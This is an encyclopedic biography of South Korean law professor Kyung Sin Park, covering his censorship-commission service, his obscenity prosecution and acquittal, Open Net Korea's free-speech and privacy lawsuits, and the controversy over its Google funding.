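# Kyung Sin Park: law professor, internet regulator, co-founder of Open Net Korea and critic of AI regulation

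## Education, early legal work and the Korea University professorship

Kyung Sin Park, who writes in English as K.S. Park, is a professor at Korea University Law School in Seoul and a co-founder and director of Open Net Korea ("Open Net"), a digital rights organisation. He has organised lawsuits over online speech, and from 2011 to 2014 he sat on the Korea Communications Standards Commission (KCSC), the nine-member state body that reviewed broadcasts and online posts in South Korea and asked platforms and network operators to remove or block posts.

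That background matters to the debate on AI because Park treats speech law and AI as one subject. In a chapter on South Korea for a report by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), he argued that a country's speech law also limits its AI. People use AI to speak, and developers train it on what other people have written, so a rule that withholds court judgments from the public also withholds them from AI.

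### South Korean rules on speech and data

Article 307 of South Korea's Criminal Act makes it a crime to damage a person's reputation, even with true statements (truth defamation). For online posts, the maximum sentence is three years in prison if the statement is true and seven if it is false. Article 311 makes insult a crime even when the speaker asserts no fact. The Constitutional Court upheld these provisions in 2020 and 2021, although the UN Human Rights Committee had advised in 2015 that truth should always be a defence.

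Large websites also had to verify users' identities before letting them post, until the Constitutional Court struck down this real-name rule in 2012. Platforms must take down illegal content when a rightsholder notifies them, and Park complains that they also remove many lawful posts. The KCSC could request removal or blocking where it thought this "necessary for nurturing sound communication ethics", a standard that covers far more than illegal material.

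Since 2011 South Korea has also had a European-style data protection law. People get limited control over data about themselves, and anyone who collects or shares such data needs their consent or another accepted ground, such as a contract or the public interest. In the chapter for Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Park objects that South Korea did not adopt a strong exemption for free expression like the one in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

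### Physics, law and film

Park emigrated from South Korea in 1986, according to his paper *Data as Public Goods or Private Properties?* (Park, 2021). He earned a physics degree from Harvard in 1992 and a law degree from UCLA in 1995.

The record is thinnest for the next five years. In his CV, hosted by UC Irvine School of Law, Park names no employer between 1995 and 2000 and gives no starting date for the Korea University post. The earliest courses he lists are American Constitutional Law and Introduction to American Law, both from 2000, so he was probably teaching in Seoul by then, though not necessarily as a professor. He also writes that he represented filmmakers and other "content makers" before and during his academic career, which suggests some private practice in the late 1990s. He names no firm or client, but offers lists of deals on request.

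Park's film work is easier to trace from 2002, when he became a legal adviser to the Korea Film Council, the state film agency, and to the Ministry of Culture. He worked on the negotiations that led to South Korea's first film co-production treaty, with France, and on negotiations over the UNESCO convention on cultural diversity. The convention affirms governments' right to support their own cultural industries, which raises the question of how such support fits with free-trade rules. Park addressed this in a 2008 article comparing three ways to write the relationship between the convention and the World Trade Organization's treaties. He also handled distribution, co-production and development deals for producers, and wrote a worldwide survey of tax incentives for film production.

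Park writes in his CV that he represented the country in negotiations on both the French treaty and the convention. UC Irvine School of Law's page, *Kyung Sin Park "KS"*, credits him with arranging the treaty but only with advising on the convention. Neither account comes from the Film Council or the ministry.

### Teaching, the law review and the clinic

Much of Park's teaching has been American law in English for Korean students. The two courses from 2000 were still running when he compiled the CV, in about 2022. From 2009 he added International Agreements, Public Interest Lawyering and a yearly course in Entertainment Law, covering topics from copyright and trademarks to privacy and net neutrality (the principle that network operators should treat all traffic alike). His 2008 textbook on entertainment law, *'Seeing' Copyright, Portrait Right and Trademarks*, introduces the law through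 pictures of material disputed in court.

In 2005 he founded the *Korea University Law Review*, by his account the country's second-oldest legal periodical in English. In 2008 he founded the law school's clinic, first called the Global Legal Clinic and now the Clinical Legal Education Center. The clinic became the base for two websites. Internetlawclinic.org, which opened in 2011, offers the public and people in the creative trades free advice on matters such as copyright, defamation and privacy. Transparency.or.kr tallies government surveillance and censorship of the internet in South Korea. The International Institute of Communications, in *Kyung-Sin Park*, dates that site to 2014.

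In 2017, Park taught Internet Law at UC Irvine and Global Censorship at UC Davis. UC Irvine has a faculty page for him, while the source for the UC Davis course is his own CV. The short biography attached to his 2025 chapter also lists a visiting post at UCLA, without a date.

The sources also differ slightly on other dates. Park gives 2008 as the end of his film advice, while UC Irvine School of Law gives 2007. His CV lists 2006 as the year he became executive director of the PSPD Law Center, the public-interest litigation arm of the civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes K.S. Park as an Academic Member* (2015) also gives 2006, but UC Irvine's page gives 2008. *Kyung Sin (KS) Park*, a profile from the Washington think tank ITIF, also gives 2008, but its wording is nearly identical to UC Irvine's, so it adds no further evidence.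 None of these differences exceeds two years or changes the order of events.

### Scholarship on speech

By his own count, Park had published 49 peer-reviewed articles in Korean by about 2022, in addition to those in English. Most of his work concerns what the state may stop people from saying or finding out. He has also edited translations of foreign judgments on shipowners' liability, and written about film monopolies and Japan's immunity from lawsuits over the "comfort women", whom its military forced into sexual slavery.

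The 2009 article *The Unconstitutionality of Insult Laws and Cyber-Insult Laws* responded to a 2008 bill. The government wanted to raise the maximum penalty for insult to two years in prison and let prosecutors act without a complaint from the victim. Park argued that the existing crime was already unconstitutional because it punishes the expression of opinions and feelings based on how they make someone else feel. Limiting the crime to bad language would not solve the problem, he argued, because how much a word hurts depends on the relative social standing of speaker and hearer and on the hearer's sense of self-worth, neither of which the speaker controls. By his count, only Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had a general insult law. He proposed replacing South Korea's with hate crime laws.

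A year later, and a year before joining the KCSC, Park (2010) argued in *Unconstitutionality of Internet Censorship by Korea Communication Standards Commission* that the body's review of online posts broke the constitutional ban on censorship. Korean courts, however, counted only review before publication as censorship. Park cited US law, under which judges have also treated an administrative body's review after publication as a prior restraint, and have allowed it only if a court quickly checks the decision or the body's discretion is very narrow. He also argued that officials in such bodies lean towards the government in disputes about public affairs and can punish a publisher in other ways, such as through subsidies and licences.

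Park said the KCSC issued more than 30,000 takedown orders a year, covering defamation and anything that might aid a crime as well as obscenity and gambling. He wanted it to drop the vaguest categories, let authors take part in the proceedings, submit its decisions to immediate judicial review and stop protecting the government and senior officials from criticism. He did not call for the KCSC to be abolished.

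Park brought this work together in two Korean-language books, *Guilty of Spreading Truth* (2012) and a 700-page volume on the freedoms of speech and communication, *표현·통신의 자유* (2013). He has also translated two books by the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whom he criticized in *Dworkin as a Partisan* (2010). He argued there that Dworkin's principles of equal concern and personal responsibility do not settle hard cases such as pornography and affirmative action. In his view, the real dispute between left and right is about how self-reliant people are, and Dworkin's principles do not resolve it.

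### Data as public good or private property

The 2021 article extends the argument about speech to data protection. Park had worked towards it in a 2015 blog post, *'One Owns Data about Oneself', Myth?*, written when a South Korean regulator was considering a "right to be forgotten", and in the 2018 essay *Data Socialism*.

He describes passing data on as speech, collecting it as learning, and using it for a new purpose as research. On this view, a law that lets people control data about themselves also lets them control, to some degree, what others say and know about them.

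Park does not think such control is always wrong, and he says it responds to a real problem. In the 1967 book *Privacy and Freedom*, the American scholar Alan Westin described "data surveillance", in which a person voluntarily gives information to get a service, and the recipient uses it in ways the person never agreed to and learns more than the person meant to reveal. Contract law is a weak remedy because a company is bound only by promises it has made, and most individuals lack the bargaining power to obtain any. Westin proposed treating the data like property, so that the recipient needs consent by default. Park compares this to borrowing a car for the weekend grocery shopping, where the borrower must ask again before lending it to someone else or taking it on a long trip.

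The case for ownership therefore rests on unequal bargaining power when people disclose information. It doesn't apply to information that is already lawfully public. Park's example is the sentence "K.S. Park is a professor". Thousands of students know it, he has told many people himself, and it would be absurd if he could control who repeats it.

He thinks European law has made roughly this mistake. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice ordered Google to drop links from its search results for Mario Costeja's name to notices of a court-ordered auction of his house sixteen years earlier. The notices were true, and the law had required their publication. The court relied on the idea that they were no longer relevant and did not ask for proof that they had harmed him. Park replies that information is relevant only to some purpose. The notices may be useless to someone checking Costeja's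 present finances but useful to a researcher studying his profession.

Park considers the GDPR's exemptions for journalism, scholarship, art and matters of public interest too uncertain to protect speech about public affairs. People can judge whether information is of public interest only once they have seen it, and the law may stop them from seeing it. Speakers have to guess how a court will strike the balance, and cautious ones say nothing. He also objects in principle to making people show that their speech serves the public, which he considers a fair demand only of broadcasters with a state-granted monopoly. He therefore wants the law to exempt whole categories of information in advance, as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Taiwan do with publicly available data. The strongest example is court judgments, which South Korean courts release only after costly anonymisation. This makes it hard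 to study how judges decide.

Park also argues that a fact can be about more than one person. "X hit Y" is data about both the attacker and the victim, and he sees no reason why X should own it. He concedes that a public-interest defence would usually protect a victim who speaks out, but argues that she should not need one. He cites no case in which an offender silenced a victim this way, so the example is relevant to who should have to justify themselves, not to how often the harm occurs.

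Park recognizes that the weak point is the meaning of "public". American courts have long held that people lose their privacy from the police in anything they share with a third party, even the numbers they dial, which the phone company can see. If "publicly available" covered all such information, the exemption would leave little for the law to protect. He therefore welcomes recent US Supreme Court rulings that gave some protection to accumulated records, such as a phone's location history. But firms that build profiles from scattered public facts also accumulate records. Park raises their case but offers only case-by-case judgment for deciding it, which brings back some of the uncertainty he set out to remove.

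The last and most ambitious step goes beyond public information. The GDPR already allows researchers to reuse personal data without fresh consent, under safeguards such as pseudonymization, which removes identifying details so that the data can't be linked to a person without extra information. Park would build on this and treat data as a shared resource, like sunlight or scenery. He calls this "data socialism", despite the label's bad name, to stress that data protection law, applied mechanically, gives up too much of the common good for individual liberty. Drawing on the legal scholar Jane Yakowitz, he worries that each person gains a little safety by withdrawing their data while still benefiting from research on everyone else's, until too little is left to study.

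Park cites a survey of outpatients at a university hospital in northern Germany as evidence that people might accept such a scheme. Of the 503 who responded, 93% were willing to give broad consent to further use of their data, and about 76% approved of dropping the consent requirement altogether. But these were patients thinking about medical research, so their answers are weak evidence of how people would feel if an insurer or an advertiser wanted the same records. Park does not say who would run a commons of personal data, or who would decide which uses count as beneficial.

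## Public office and the prosecution over a blog post

Park took his first official role in media law in 2009, when he joined an advisory body to the National Assembly. In his CV, hosted by UC Irvine School of Law, he calls it the National Media Council and writes that the Assembly set it up to examine controversial bills on media cross-ownership, which would let one owner hold several kinds of outlet. The International Institute of Communications calls it the National Media Law Advisory Committee and says it had 20 members.

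Park writes that while on the council he "spearheaded" opposition to a bill creating a crime of "cyber-insult". His 2009 article against insult laws shows what he would have argued. His leading role rests on his own account, and the institute's profile mentions only his seat.

### How the KCSC worked

Two years later he joined the KCSC. Under its founding statute, the *Act on the Establishment and Operation of Korea Communications Commission* (English translation by the Korea Legislation Research Institute), the president appointed all nine commissioners to three-year terms. The president chose three directly, the Speaker of the National Assembly recommended three after consulting the parties' floor leaders, and the relevant standing committee recommended the other three.

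Park does not say in his CV who recommended him. A year earlier he had called the KCSC's review of online posts unconstitutional, and he later described himself as "persona non grata" to President Lee Myung-bak's government, so he seems much more likely to have held one of the Assembly's six seats than one of Lee's three. He was presumably a part-time commissioner, since the three full-time members could not hold other jobs and he lists a course he taught at Korea University every year.

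According to Freedom House's *South Korea* (2017), cases came from the KCSC's own monitoring officers and from requests by individuals and other state agencies. The commissioners, or a subcommittee of up to five, compared each post with the KCSC's deliberation rules. If a majority of those present found a violation, the KCSC sent the platform or network operator a "request for correction". The request could be to delete or block the post, suspend or end the user's service, or label the material as harmful to minors.

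The word "request" is misleading because the company had to report at once what it had done and could face an order if it left certain kinds of illegal content online. The KCSC could ask the Korea Communications Commission (KCC), a separate government regulator, to issue that order. According to Freedom House, the penalty for noncompliance was up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won (about $18,000).

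Companies and users had 15 days to object. The KCSC then reviewed its own decision, and nobody could file a second objection with it. Freedom House found that only 0.07% of cases led to an appeal. That might mean that most decisions were uncontroversial, or that many users did not hear about the decision in time or saw little point in asking the same body again.

The number of websites and pages blocked or deleted grew quickly during Park's term. Park's *Administrative Internet Censorship by KCSC* counts 39,296 blocked on foreign servers and 17,827 deleted from domestic ones in 2012, a total of 57,123. In 2013 the total was 104,400. The South China Morning Post's *South Korean professor fined for book about 'comfort women'* reports that the number of cases the KCSC deemed actionable tripled between 2011 and 2015.

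The full commission held regular meetings twice a month, so the 2013 total works out to more than 4,000 items per meeting. Even with subcommittees sharing the work, commissioners can't have given most items much thought. Park also points out that Australia's regulator blocked only about 500 sites or pages a year in 2012 and 2013, though the gap could reflect a narrower remit as well as greater restraint.

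### The vote and the blog post

Park writes in his CV that he gave "many dissenting opinions" as a commissioner. The best-documented dissent concerns photographs that the full commission considered on 12 July 2011. In its judgment on Park's case, the Supreme Court of Korea (2017) described the vote and what followed.

The photographs came from someone else's blog and showed male genitals, mostly with little else in the frame. Six commissioners found them obscene and therefore in breach of the deliberation rules. Park and two others disagreed. The KCSC decided to issue a request for correction, calling for deletion or termination of the user's service.

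Park had kept a blog since 2005, mostly to store research material. After joining the KCSC, he started a series called "Censor's Diary" about the commission's cases and his reactions to them. Other entries dealt with suicide, the National Security Act and abusive language about public figures.

On 20 July, eight days after the vote, he published the fourth entry, asking readers in the title whether the photographs aroused them. He reproduced eight pictures of genitals and one of a naked man from behind. He said the commission had ruled the material obscene, quoted the rule it had applied, and explained why he thought the decision was wrong.

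The rule covered material that seriously threatened social order and aroused sexual desire in a way contrary to sexual morality, and it listed detailed depictions of genitals as one example. Park argued that if pictures like these, with no sexual act and no story leading to one, were enough to break the rule, then the conditions about social order and arousal had no effect, and any detailed depiction of genitals would break it.

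Park accepted that the images might be harmful to minors, but a finding of obscenity outlawed them everywhere, even for adults. He called the pictures a most basic form of self-expression, regardless of who had made them or how badly, and argued that the state should not punish expression unless it posed a clear and present danger to social order.

He later added a realist painting of a woman's genitals and wrote that it was no different from the photographs. In *Not All Genitalia Images Are Obscene*, an article for the news site Korea Exposé, Koo identifies the painting as Gustave Courbet's *L'Origine du monde*. Park took the photographs down after a week.

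Koo also writes that all eight other commissioners sided against Park, but two of them agreed with him in the vote. Koo may instead be describing the commissioners' reaction to the blog post.

### Conviction and acquittal

Prosecutors charged Park with publicly displaying obscene images over a communications network. The maximum penalty was a year in prison or a fine of 10 million won. The trial court convicted him, but the Seoul High Court overturned the conviction on 18 October 2012.

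The High Court looked at the post as a whole and held that the photographs were not obscene. It accepted that they were vulgar, but Park had added no sexual commentary of his own, had set out the KCSC's rule beneath them and had argued against the majority's reading of it. Prosecutors appealed.

Five years later, on 26 October 2017, the Supreme Court dismissed the appeal. It ruled on the substance, upholding the acquittal but rejecting the High Court's reasoning, although Koo describes the decision as a refusal to accept the case.

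The Supreme Court first considered the photographs alone. Its test for obscenity requires more than vulgarity. The material must depict sexual matters so explicitly that it degrades human dignity, appeal only to sexual interest, and have no literary, artistic, ideological, scientific, medical or educational value. Courts apply the test from the standpoint of an average member of society and disregard the author's intent.

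The court said that a penis is a part of the body and that showing one is not automatically obscene. It found these pictures obscene because nothing around them in the original blog gave them any such value, and because their captions and close framing emphasised arousal and exposure in public, including one picture whose title set it on a bus.

The court then asked whether Park had nevertheless been entitled to post them. Article 20 of the Criminal Act excuses conduct that does not violate accepted social norms. The court reasoned that publishing obscene material together with artistic, scholarly or other expression can be justified if that expression, or the competition of ideas, offsets the harm.

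Park's post qualified on three grounds:

- **Purpose.** He wanted to challenge the commission's view of obscenity, and the court considered this legitimate in light of his profession, his public activities and his academic field.
- **Means.** He could have made his point without showing the pictures uncensored. Still, readers needed to see both the material and the rule to follow the argument, and although anyone could open the blog, the court saw no sign that it was widely known among the general public or teenagers.
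- **Balance of interests.** The pictures showed no intercourse, violence or minors, and Park had removed them after a week.

The judges noted that the commentary lacked deep analysis and the structure of an academic paper, and that its view of obscenity was not the generally accepted one. They still found it sufficient as a short statement of opinion suited to the internet.

### Who has to justify the post

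Park won his case, but the court did not accept the argument he had made as a commissioner. He told Koo that the court could have found that the images had social value and were not obscene. Instead, it had treated them as obscene and excused him because of his legal commentary. Park said "the decision has shifted the burden of proof" because prosecutors previously had to prove that images lacked social or academic value, whereas now people would have to think about the social significance of posting them.

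This seems too strong as a description of the formal rule. The Supreme Court concluded that the evidence did not sufficiently prove the posting unlawful, which leaves the burden of proof with the prosecution. It also kept the absence of social value as part of the definition of obscenity.

The practical worry is better founded, because under the Supreme Court's approach someone who reposts an obscene image depends on a judge's view of their purpose, method and audience. The High Court's approach allowed for context to prevent an image from being obscene at all. Park was helped partly by being a law professor who worked on the subject, and it's unclear how an anonymous user with a one-line comment would fare.

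Park also questioned the timing of his acquittal. The case had been before the Supreme Court for five years under a chief justice whom Lee had appointed, and the acquittal came the month after a new chief justice took office. Park said this made him "think a little bit about independence of the judiciary". The timing is suggestive but doesn't show that anyone delayed the case, and the High Court had acquitted Park while Lee was still president.

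The commission's stricter view is defensible. In its *Ban on Internet Distribution of Obscene Materials Case* (2009), the Constitutional Court of Korea had upheld criminal punishment for distributing obscene material online. The court recognised obscene expression as constitutionally protected speech, but found the offence neither too vague nor too restrictive. So the six commissioners were enforcing a valid prohibition, and the Supreme Court later agreed with them about these photographs.

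A simple test is also more practical for a body that handles tens of thousands of items a year. And removal decisions start to look optional if a commissioner who loses a vote can repost the same images with a comment attached.

Koo says the KCSC and the police often used a test based on visible genitals alone. That test goes further than the Supreme Court allowed. Applying it also makes little use of the milder option in the KCSC's own procedures. If the commission was mainly concerned that teenagers might see the pictures, it could have asked for a label.

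### The right to a hearing

In his 2010 article, Park had proposed that authors take part in KCSC proceedings. An amendment to the founding statute, in force since 20 January 2015, partly provided for this. It required the KCSC to let the person concerned comment before it requested a correction, and to explain how to object or go to court.

The exceptions are broad. The KCSC could skip the hearing in urgent cases of public safety or welfare, when a final court judgment had already settled the relevant facts, or when the person waived the right. It could also skip it when it had no contact details and a hearing was clearly impracticable or unnecessary. This last exception may matter a lot, because more than two-thirds of the items in Park's 2012 count were on foreign servers, where the owner is often hard to reach.

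Park writes in his CV that he and the legislator Yoo Seung-hui "succeeded in passing" the law in December 2014, while he was a commissioner. Freedom House dates its passage to 29 December, but Park had already left the KCSC by then. The National Human Rights Commission's programme for a forum on broadcasting review, held on 3 November 2014, lists him as a former commissioner. The amendment matches what he had been asking for, but the credit he gives himself and Yoo rests on his own account.

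### What replaced the KCSC

The KCSC lasted another decade. By 2024 critics were accusing it of punishing hostile news coverage and censoring online content on behalf of President Yoon Suk Yeol. The Democratic Party, then in opposition, wanted to make the KCSC's chair a ministerial-level political appointee whom the National Assembly could impeach.

Article 21 Net, a coalition named after the constitutional guarantee of free speech, opposed the plan in a December 2024 statement that Open Net published as *The "Ryu Hee-rim Impeachment Act" Inappropriate in Both Its Direction and Procedure* (2025). The coalition shared the complaints about the conduct of Ryu, the chair at the time, but argued that a higher political rank would tie the commission more closely to whoever held power. It wanted to narrow the KCSC's mandate first.

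The idea returned in 2025 as part of a larger reorganisation, after the Democratic Party won the presidency. A bill by the legislator Kim Hyun proposed to abolish the KCSC and create a new review body, again with a politically appointed chair, and with an added mandate to review the "public morals" of digital content. In *The Audiovisual Media and Communications Review Committee Will Become an Administrative Censorship* (2025), a joint statement published by Open Net, 15 civil society groups argued that the bill would turn a nominally independent commission into a direct arm of the administration, violating the constitutional ban on censorship. They cited the 2024 blocking of a satirical video of Yoon as a warning about morals review. They preferred independent self-regulation, with the state body's powers cut back or abolished.

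The National Assembly passed the reorganisation in September. The KCC, the separate regulator, relaunched on 1 October with a wider remit and seven members, as MLex reported in *Restructured communications regulator becomes Korea Media Communications Commission* (2025). Asia Business Daily's *National Assembly Passes Bill to Abolish Korea Communications Commission* gives the English name of the body that took over content review as the Broadcasting, Media, and Communications Review Committee. Its chair is a political appointee who faces a parliamentary hearing and possible impeachment.

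The outgoing head of the KCC called this arrangement dangerous. Asia Business Daily quotes her citing the concerns of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, whose Law Center Park has directed. Supporters of the change have a fair point about accountability, because the old statute allowed a commissioner to be removed only on a few narrow grounds, such as illness or a breach of duty. Impeachment gives the Assembly a way to act against a chair who abuses the office. It does much less to help a user whose post has been taken down, and a chair who fears the Assembly's majority may become more careful about that majority's critics.

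## Court cases, Open Net Korea and international networks

Park's best-known lawsuits began at the PSPD Law Center and, from 2013, at Open Net. He usually organised the case or testified as an expert, while other lawyers represented the parties. His biographies mostly don't distinguish between these roles, so it helps to check them against the judgments.

### The PSPD Law Center

In one of the center's early cases, Woo Jong-hyun sued the portal Naver and the Korean Music Copyright Association for damages over the removal of a home video. In February 2009 he had filmed his five-year-old daughter singing part of a pop hit, "I am Crazy", and posted the clip on his Naver blog. That June the association sent Naver about 16,000 takedown notices, including one for the clip, which Naver removed and refused to restore. These facts come from the entry *Seoul High Court Decision 2010Na35260, October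 13, 2010* in WILMAP, a database on intermediary liability (the legal responsibility of platforms for what their users post).

In his CV, hosted by UC Irvine School of Law, Park writes that the center won what he calls the world's first damages judgment against a copyright holder for a bad-faith takedown notice. He also credits the center with a 2013 damages award against the prosecutors' office, which had seized a person's emails without telling them.

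Park lists five free-speech disputes in which he testified as an expert and writes that favourable outcomes followed "as a result". One defendant was the photographer Park Jung-geun, whom prosecutors charged under the National Security Act for retweeting North Korean posts. A district court gave him a suspended ten-month sentence. North Korea Tech's *South Korea's Supreme Court confirms acquittal of Pyongyang retweeter* reports that an appeals court recognised the posts as satire and acquitted him, and that the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal. The article doesn't mention K.S. Park's testimony, so its effect on the outcome is unclear.

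### The Minerva case

"Minerva" was the pen name of a blogger who wrote about the economy on Agora, a forum on the portal Daum. On 30 July 2008 he posted that South Korea's foreign reserves had run out and that currency exchange had stopped. In another post he claimed that the government had ordered seven major banks and some large exporters to stop buying dollars. Prosecutors charged him with making a false communication over a telecommunications network "with the intent to harm the public interest". The offence carried up to five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won.

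The Constitutional Court of Korea struck down the crime of false communication by seven votes to two in *Criminal Penalty on False Communication* (2010), because the term "public interest" in the provision was too vague. People disagree about what the public interest is, and several public interests can conflict in the same case, so an ordinary person could not tell which purposes the law prohibited. The court had joined Minerva's petition with one from a user who had posted that police raped a woman during a protest.

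Four of the seven justices in the majority also found "false communication" unclear. They said the legislature had meant to punish people who communicated under someone else's name, and that prosecutors had only recently begun using the provision against false content, after not using it for decades. Five justices held that the provision restricted too much speech, because the constitution also protects false statements and people unsure of the law would keep quiet. The two dissenters thought the wording was clear enough and stressed that false information spreads quickly online and is hard to correct.

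Park had published an article against "false news" crimes in 2009, and he presumably made similar arguments in his testimony. But the English text of the decision omits the parties' arguments, so his influence is hard to trace. Minerva's lead lawyer was Park Je-sung of Bom Law Firm. The trial court had acquitted Minerva more than a year before the constitutional ruling struck down the law, so the ruling can't have caused the acquittal, although it undercut the prosecutors' appeal.

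### The real-name rule

Park had a larger part in the challenge to the real-name rule. He writes in Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023) that the PSPD Law Center and the digital rights group Jinbonet filed the challenge in January 2010, and that he testified at the hearing that July. He was therefore an expert witness in a case his own organisation had brought. The judgment lists Cheon Jong-won as counsel for the three individual applicants and Kim Key-joong as counsel for Media Today, an online newspaper with a separate petition.

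The individuals had tried to comment anonymously on YouTube and two Korean news sites. By then the rule covered any site with at least 100,000 daily users, and the number of sites affected had risen from 37 in 2008 to 153 in 2009. Operators had to keep the identity records until six months after a post came down, so they might have to keep them indefinitely if the post stayed up.

The Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously found the rule unconstitutional on 23 August 2012, in *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2 etc*. The judges used a proportionality test, under which a law must have a legitimate aim, use suitable means, be the mildest measure that would work, and do more good than harm.

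The court accepted that the state could try to reduce abuse and help victims identify their attackers, and that identity checks were a suitable means. But it found that the rule failed on the other two points. Police could often trace a poster through an IP address, platforms could remove or temporarily block a post, and victims could use ordinary criminal and civil law. Posters could also evade the checks by using another person's name and resident registration number.

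The KCC's own research showed no significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts under the rule. Korean users were moving to foreign sites, and foreigners without a resident registration number could not post. The stored records could leak, and many people with lawful things to say might stay silent for fear of punishment. The court concluded that the rule treated citizens as potential wrongdoers for the convenience of investigators.

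Park wrote that the decision incorporated almost all the petitioners' arguments "plus more", which is slightly generous. The judges called the rule a prior restriction on speech but rejected the claim that it was prior censorship, because the rule applied regardless of what a post said. They also declined to rule separately on the equality claim.

Several groups share credit for the victory. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network, credits its member Jinbonet, while PSPD's *Welcoming the Constitutional Court's Decision against Real Name Registration* (2012) emphasises PSPD's petitions. But the court later voted 5–4 to uphold identity checks on message boards run by public institutions, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

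### Giving users' identities to the police

A separate law let telecommunications companies and portals give investigators a user's name, address and resident registration number without a warrant. On the day it struck down the real-name rule, the Constitutional Court dismissed a challenge to this law because companies did not have to comply with police requests. PSPD saw the dismissal as useful, arguing that companies should refuse the requests if they were free to do so.

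The Law Center was also behind a damages suit against a major portal that had disclosed a user's identity. Park writes in his CV that this 2012 case led all the major portals to stop complying with requests for users' identities. The three big telephone companies continued to comply, but he writes that another suit in 2015 forced them to tell users, when asked, whether they had released their data. Open Net (2022) later said that Naver and Kakao, which runs South Korea's main messaging app, provided identities only when investigators presented a court order. This supports his account of the portals' practice, but it comes from his own organisation and doesn't show that the lawsuit caused the change.

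The law itself was harder to change. By 2022 the Supreme Court had held, in a user's damages suit, that a company acted lawfully if it followed the form and procedure in the statute. Park doesn't mention this ruling in his CV. On 21 July 2022, the Constitutional Court found the law unconstitutional, but on narrower grounds than campaigners wanted. It held that the law violated due process because it didn't require anyone to notify the people whose data investigators obtained. The court did not require a warrant, and it considered the disclosures proportionate because they helped early investigations and covered limited information.

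In the subscriber data case, users gained a right to notice, but the court did not ban disclosure without a warrant. Readers could easily conclude otherwise from UC Irvine School of Law's faculty page, which lists the law on "warrantless seizure of subscriber identity data" among those that Park's organisations struck down or defended against.

Open Net welcomed the notice requirement but objected that the two courts' reasoning left nobody responsible. It argued that a company that discloses data voluntarily should be responsible for any invasion of privacy, yet the Supreme Court protects a company that follows the procedure. If the company has no real choice, Open Net argued, the state should need a warrant. It also disputed the idea that a name and address reveal little, because matching a nickname to a person can show that they were in a private chat with someone under investigation.

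### How Open Net began

Park traces Open Net to the real-name case, which brought together internet businesses, academics and civic groups. He dates its formation to early 2013. An Open Net researcher's speaker biography at DebConf, a free software developers' conference, gives 2012, while OONI's *Open Net Korea* gives January 2013. Wikiwand's *OpenNet (organization)*, a less authoritative source, says the group formed on 4 February 2013 and received government approval on 7 March. The organisation's financial accounts list 2022 as its tenth financial period, which also fits 2013. The most likely explanation for the earlier date is that the founders began planning after the August 2012 ruling.

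None of these sources gives a complete list of founders. Wikiwand lists seven "key people", including Park, Kang Jeong-soo and Kim Keechang, a Korea University law professor who translated the real-name judgment into English. OONI, which measures internet censorship, says Open Net aims to protect expression and privacy, defend net neutrality, open up public data, and reform intellectual property law and rules that block innovation. Open Net campaigned early on against the government-backed certificates that South Koreans needed for online payments.

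Park started as Open Net's litigation director, and the Global Network Initiative still used that title for him in 2015. Open Net's board page now lists him as executive director and Kang as president. The former legislator You Seung-hee is also on the board. Park, who spells her name Yoo Seung-hui, credits her with helping to pass the law on KCSC hearings.

### Money from Google

Open Net depends almost entirely on donations, which vary a lot from year to year. The figures below, in millions of won, come from its *Audited Financial Statements* (2023) and *Financial Statement Confirmation* (2025). A tax accountant certified that the later statement matches Open Net's tax filing but did not verify individual items.

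| Year | Donations | Surplus or loss | Litigation spending | International spending |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2021 | 312 | −65 | 108 | 0.3 |
| 2022 | 424 | −34 | 110 | 11 |
| 2023 | 773 | +213 | 14 | 48 |
| 2024 | 262 | −204 | 4 | 75 |

Some of the sharp fall in litigation spending may be due to a change in accounting. Salaries rose from 47 million won in 2022 to 194 million in 2023, which suggests that earlier accounts recorded staff time under individual projects. The increase in international spending is harder to explain that way.

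Neither set of accounts names the donors. Their identity became a political issue in October 2022, when Open Net was campaigning against bills that would make Google pay Korean network operators. *Citizen Group 'Open Net' Supporting Google Was Created by Google* (Cha, 2022) reports that the legislator Byun Jae-il cited Open Net's 2020 financial report, which listed Google Korea as the only founding donor, with 300 million won. Google Korea gave another 220 million won in 2020, or 51.4% of that year's donations. The founding gift matches the 300 million won endowment still on Open Net's balance sheet in 2024.

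Byun put Google's donations to Open Net from 2013 to 2021 at 1.36 billion won (about $950,000), Lee (2022) reported in *Open Net in the pocket of Google Korea*. He raised the total to 1.7 billion after Open Net republished its 2017 accounts, according to Asia Economy's *Assemblyman Byeon Jae-il*. He also accused Open Net of leaving donation spending out of its 2018 accounts. He said it was suspected of publishing columns favourable to big technology companies after Netflix paid about 20 million won towards a trip to a trade fair.

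Google Korea's president, Kim Kyung-hoon, answered that Open Net seemed to have received donations for a long time and that such gifts did not need his approval. None of the three articles includes a reply from Open Net about its funding.

Lee's description of Open Net as founded with Google's "sole sponsorship" fits the founding gift, but almost half of the 2020 donations came from elsewhere. Byun also challenged Google over a public filing that listed its 2020 donations as only 40 million won, although Open Net had disclosed the larger figure. A group that gets half its income from one company has an obvious conflict of interest when it campaigns on that company's costs. That is a reason to check its arguments closely, though they could still be right.

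### 4shared and the blocking of whole websites

As Open Net's litigation director, Park worked on a case against his former commission, the KCSC, which had blocked 4shared.com, a file-hosting service that some people used to share pirated material. Park writes in his CV that he successfully challenged the block in 2015.

According to Slashdot's *4Shared Wins Court Case To Overcome Piracy Blockade*, the court accepted that users sometimes stored pirated files but found that 4shared was not set up specifically to facilitate infringement. The company's Mike Wilson said it was the first time 4shared had fought a state internet censorship body in court.

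In March 2016, the KCSC blocked North Korea Tech, a news site run by the British reporter Martyn Williams, after a report from the National Intelligence Service. Williams sued with legal support from Open Net. According to Open Net's *Court of appeals confirmed that the blocking of "North Korea Tech" website*, the court held that the state may block an entire site only in exceptional circumstances, when the site as a whole is illegal. Without this limit, a few unlawful items would be enough to block an entire file host or news archive.

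### Who pays for internet traffic

Open Net's biggest public campaign was about the charges between network operators and the companies whose content they carry. Until 2016, large Korean operators exchanged traffic without charging each other. A new rule, "sending party network pays", then required an operator to pay for traffic it sent to another operator of the same rank. *When Over-The-Top Is Over the Top* (Jeong and Ali, 2026) traces several disputes that followed.

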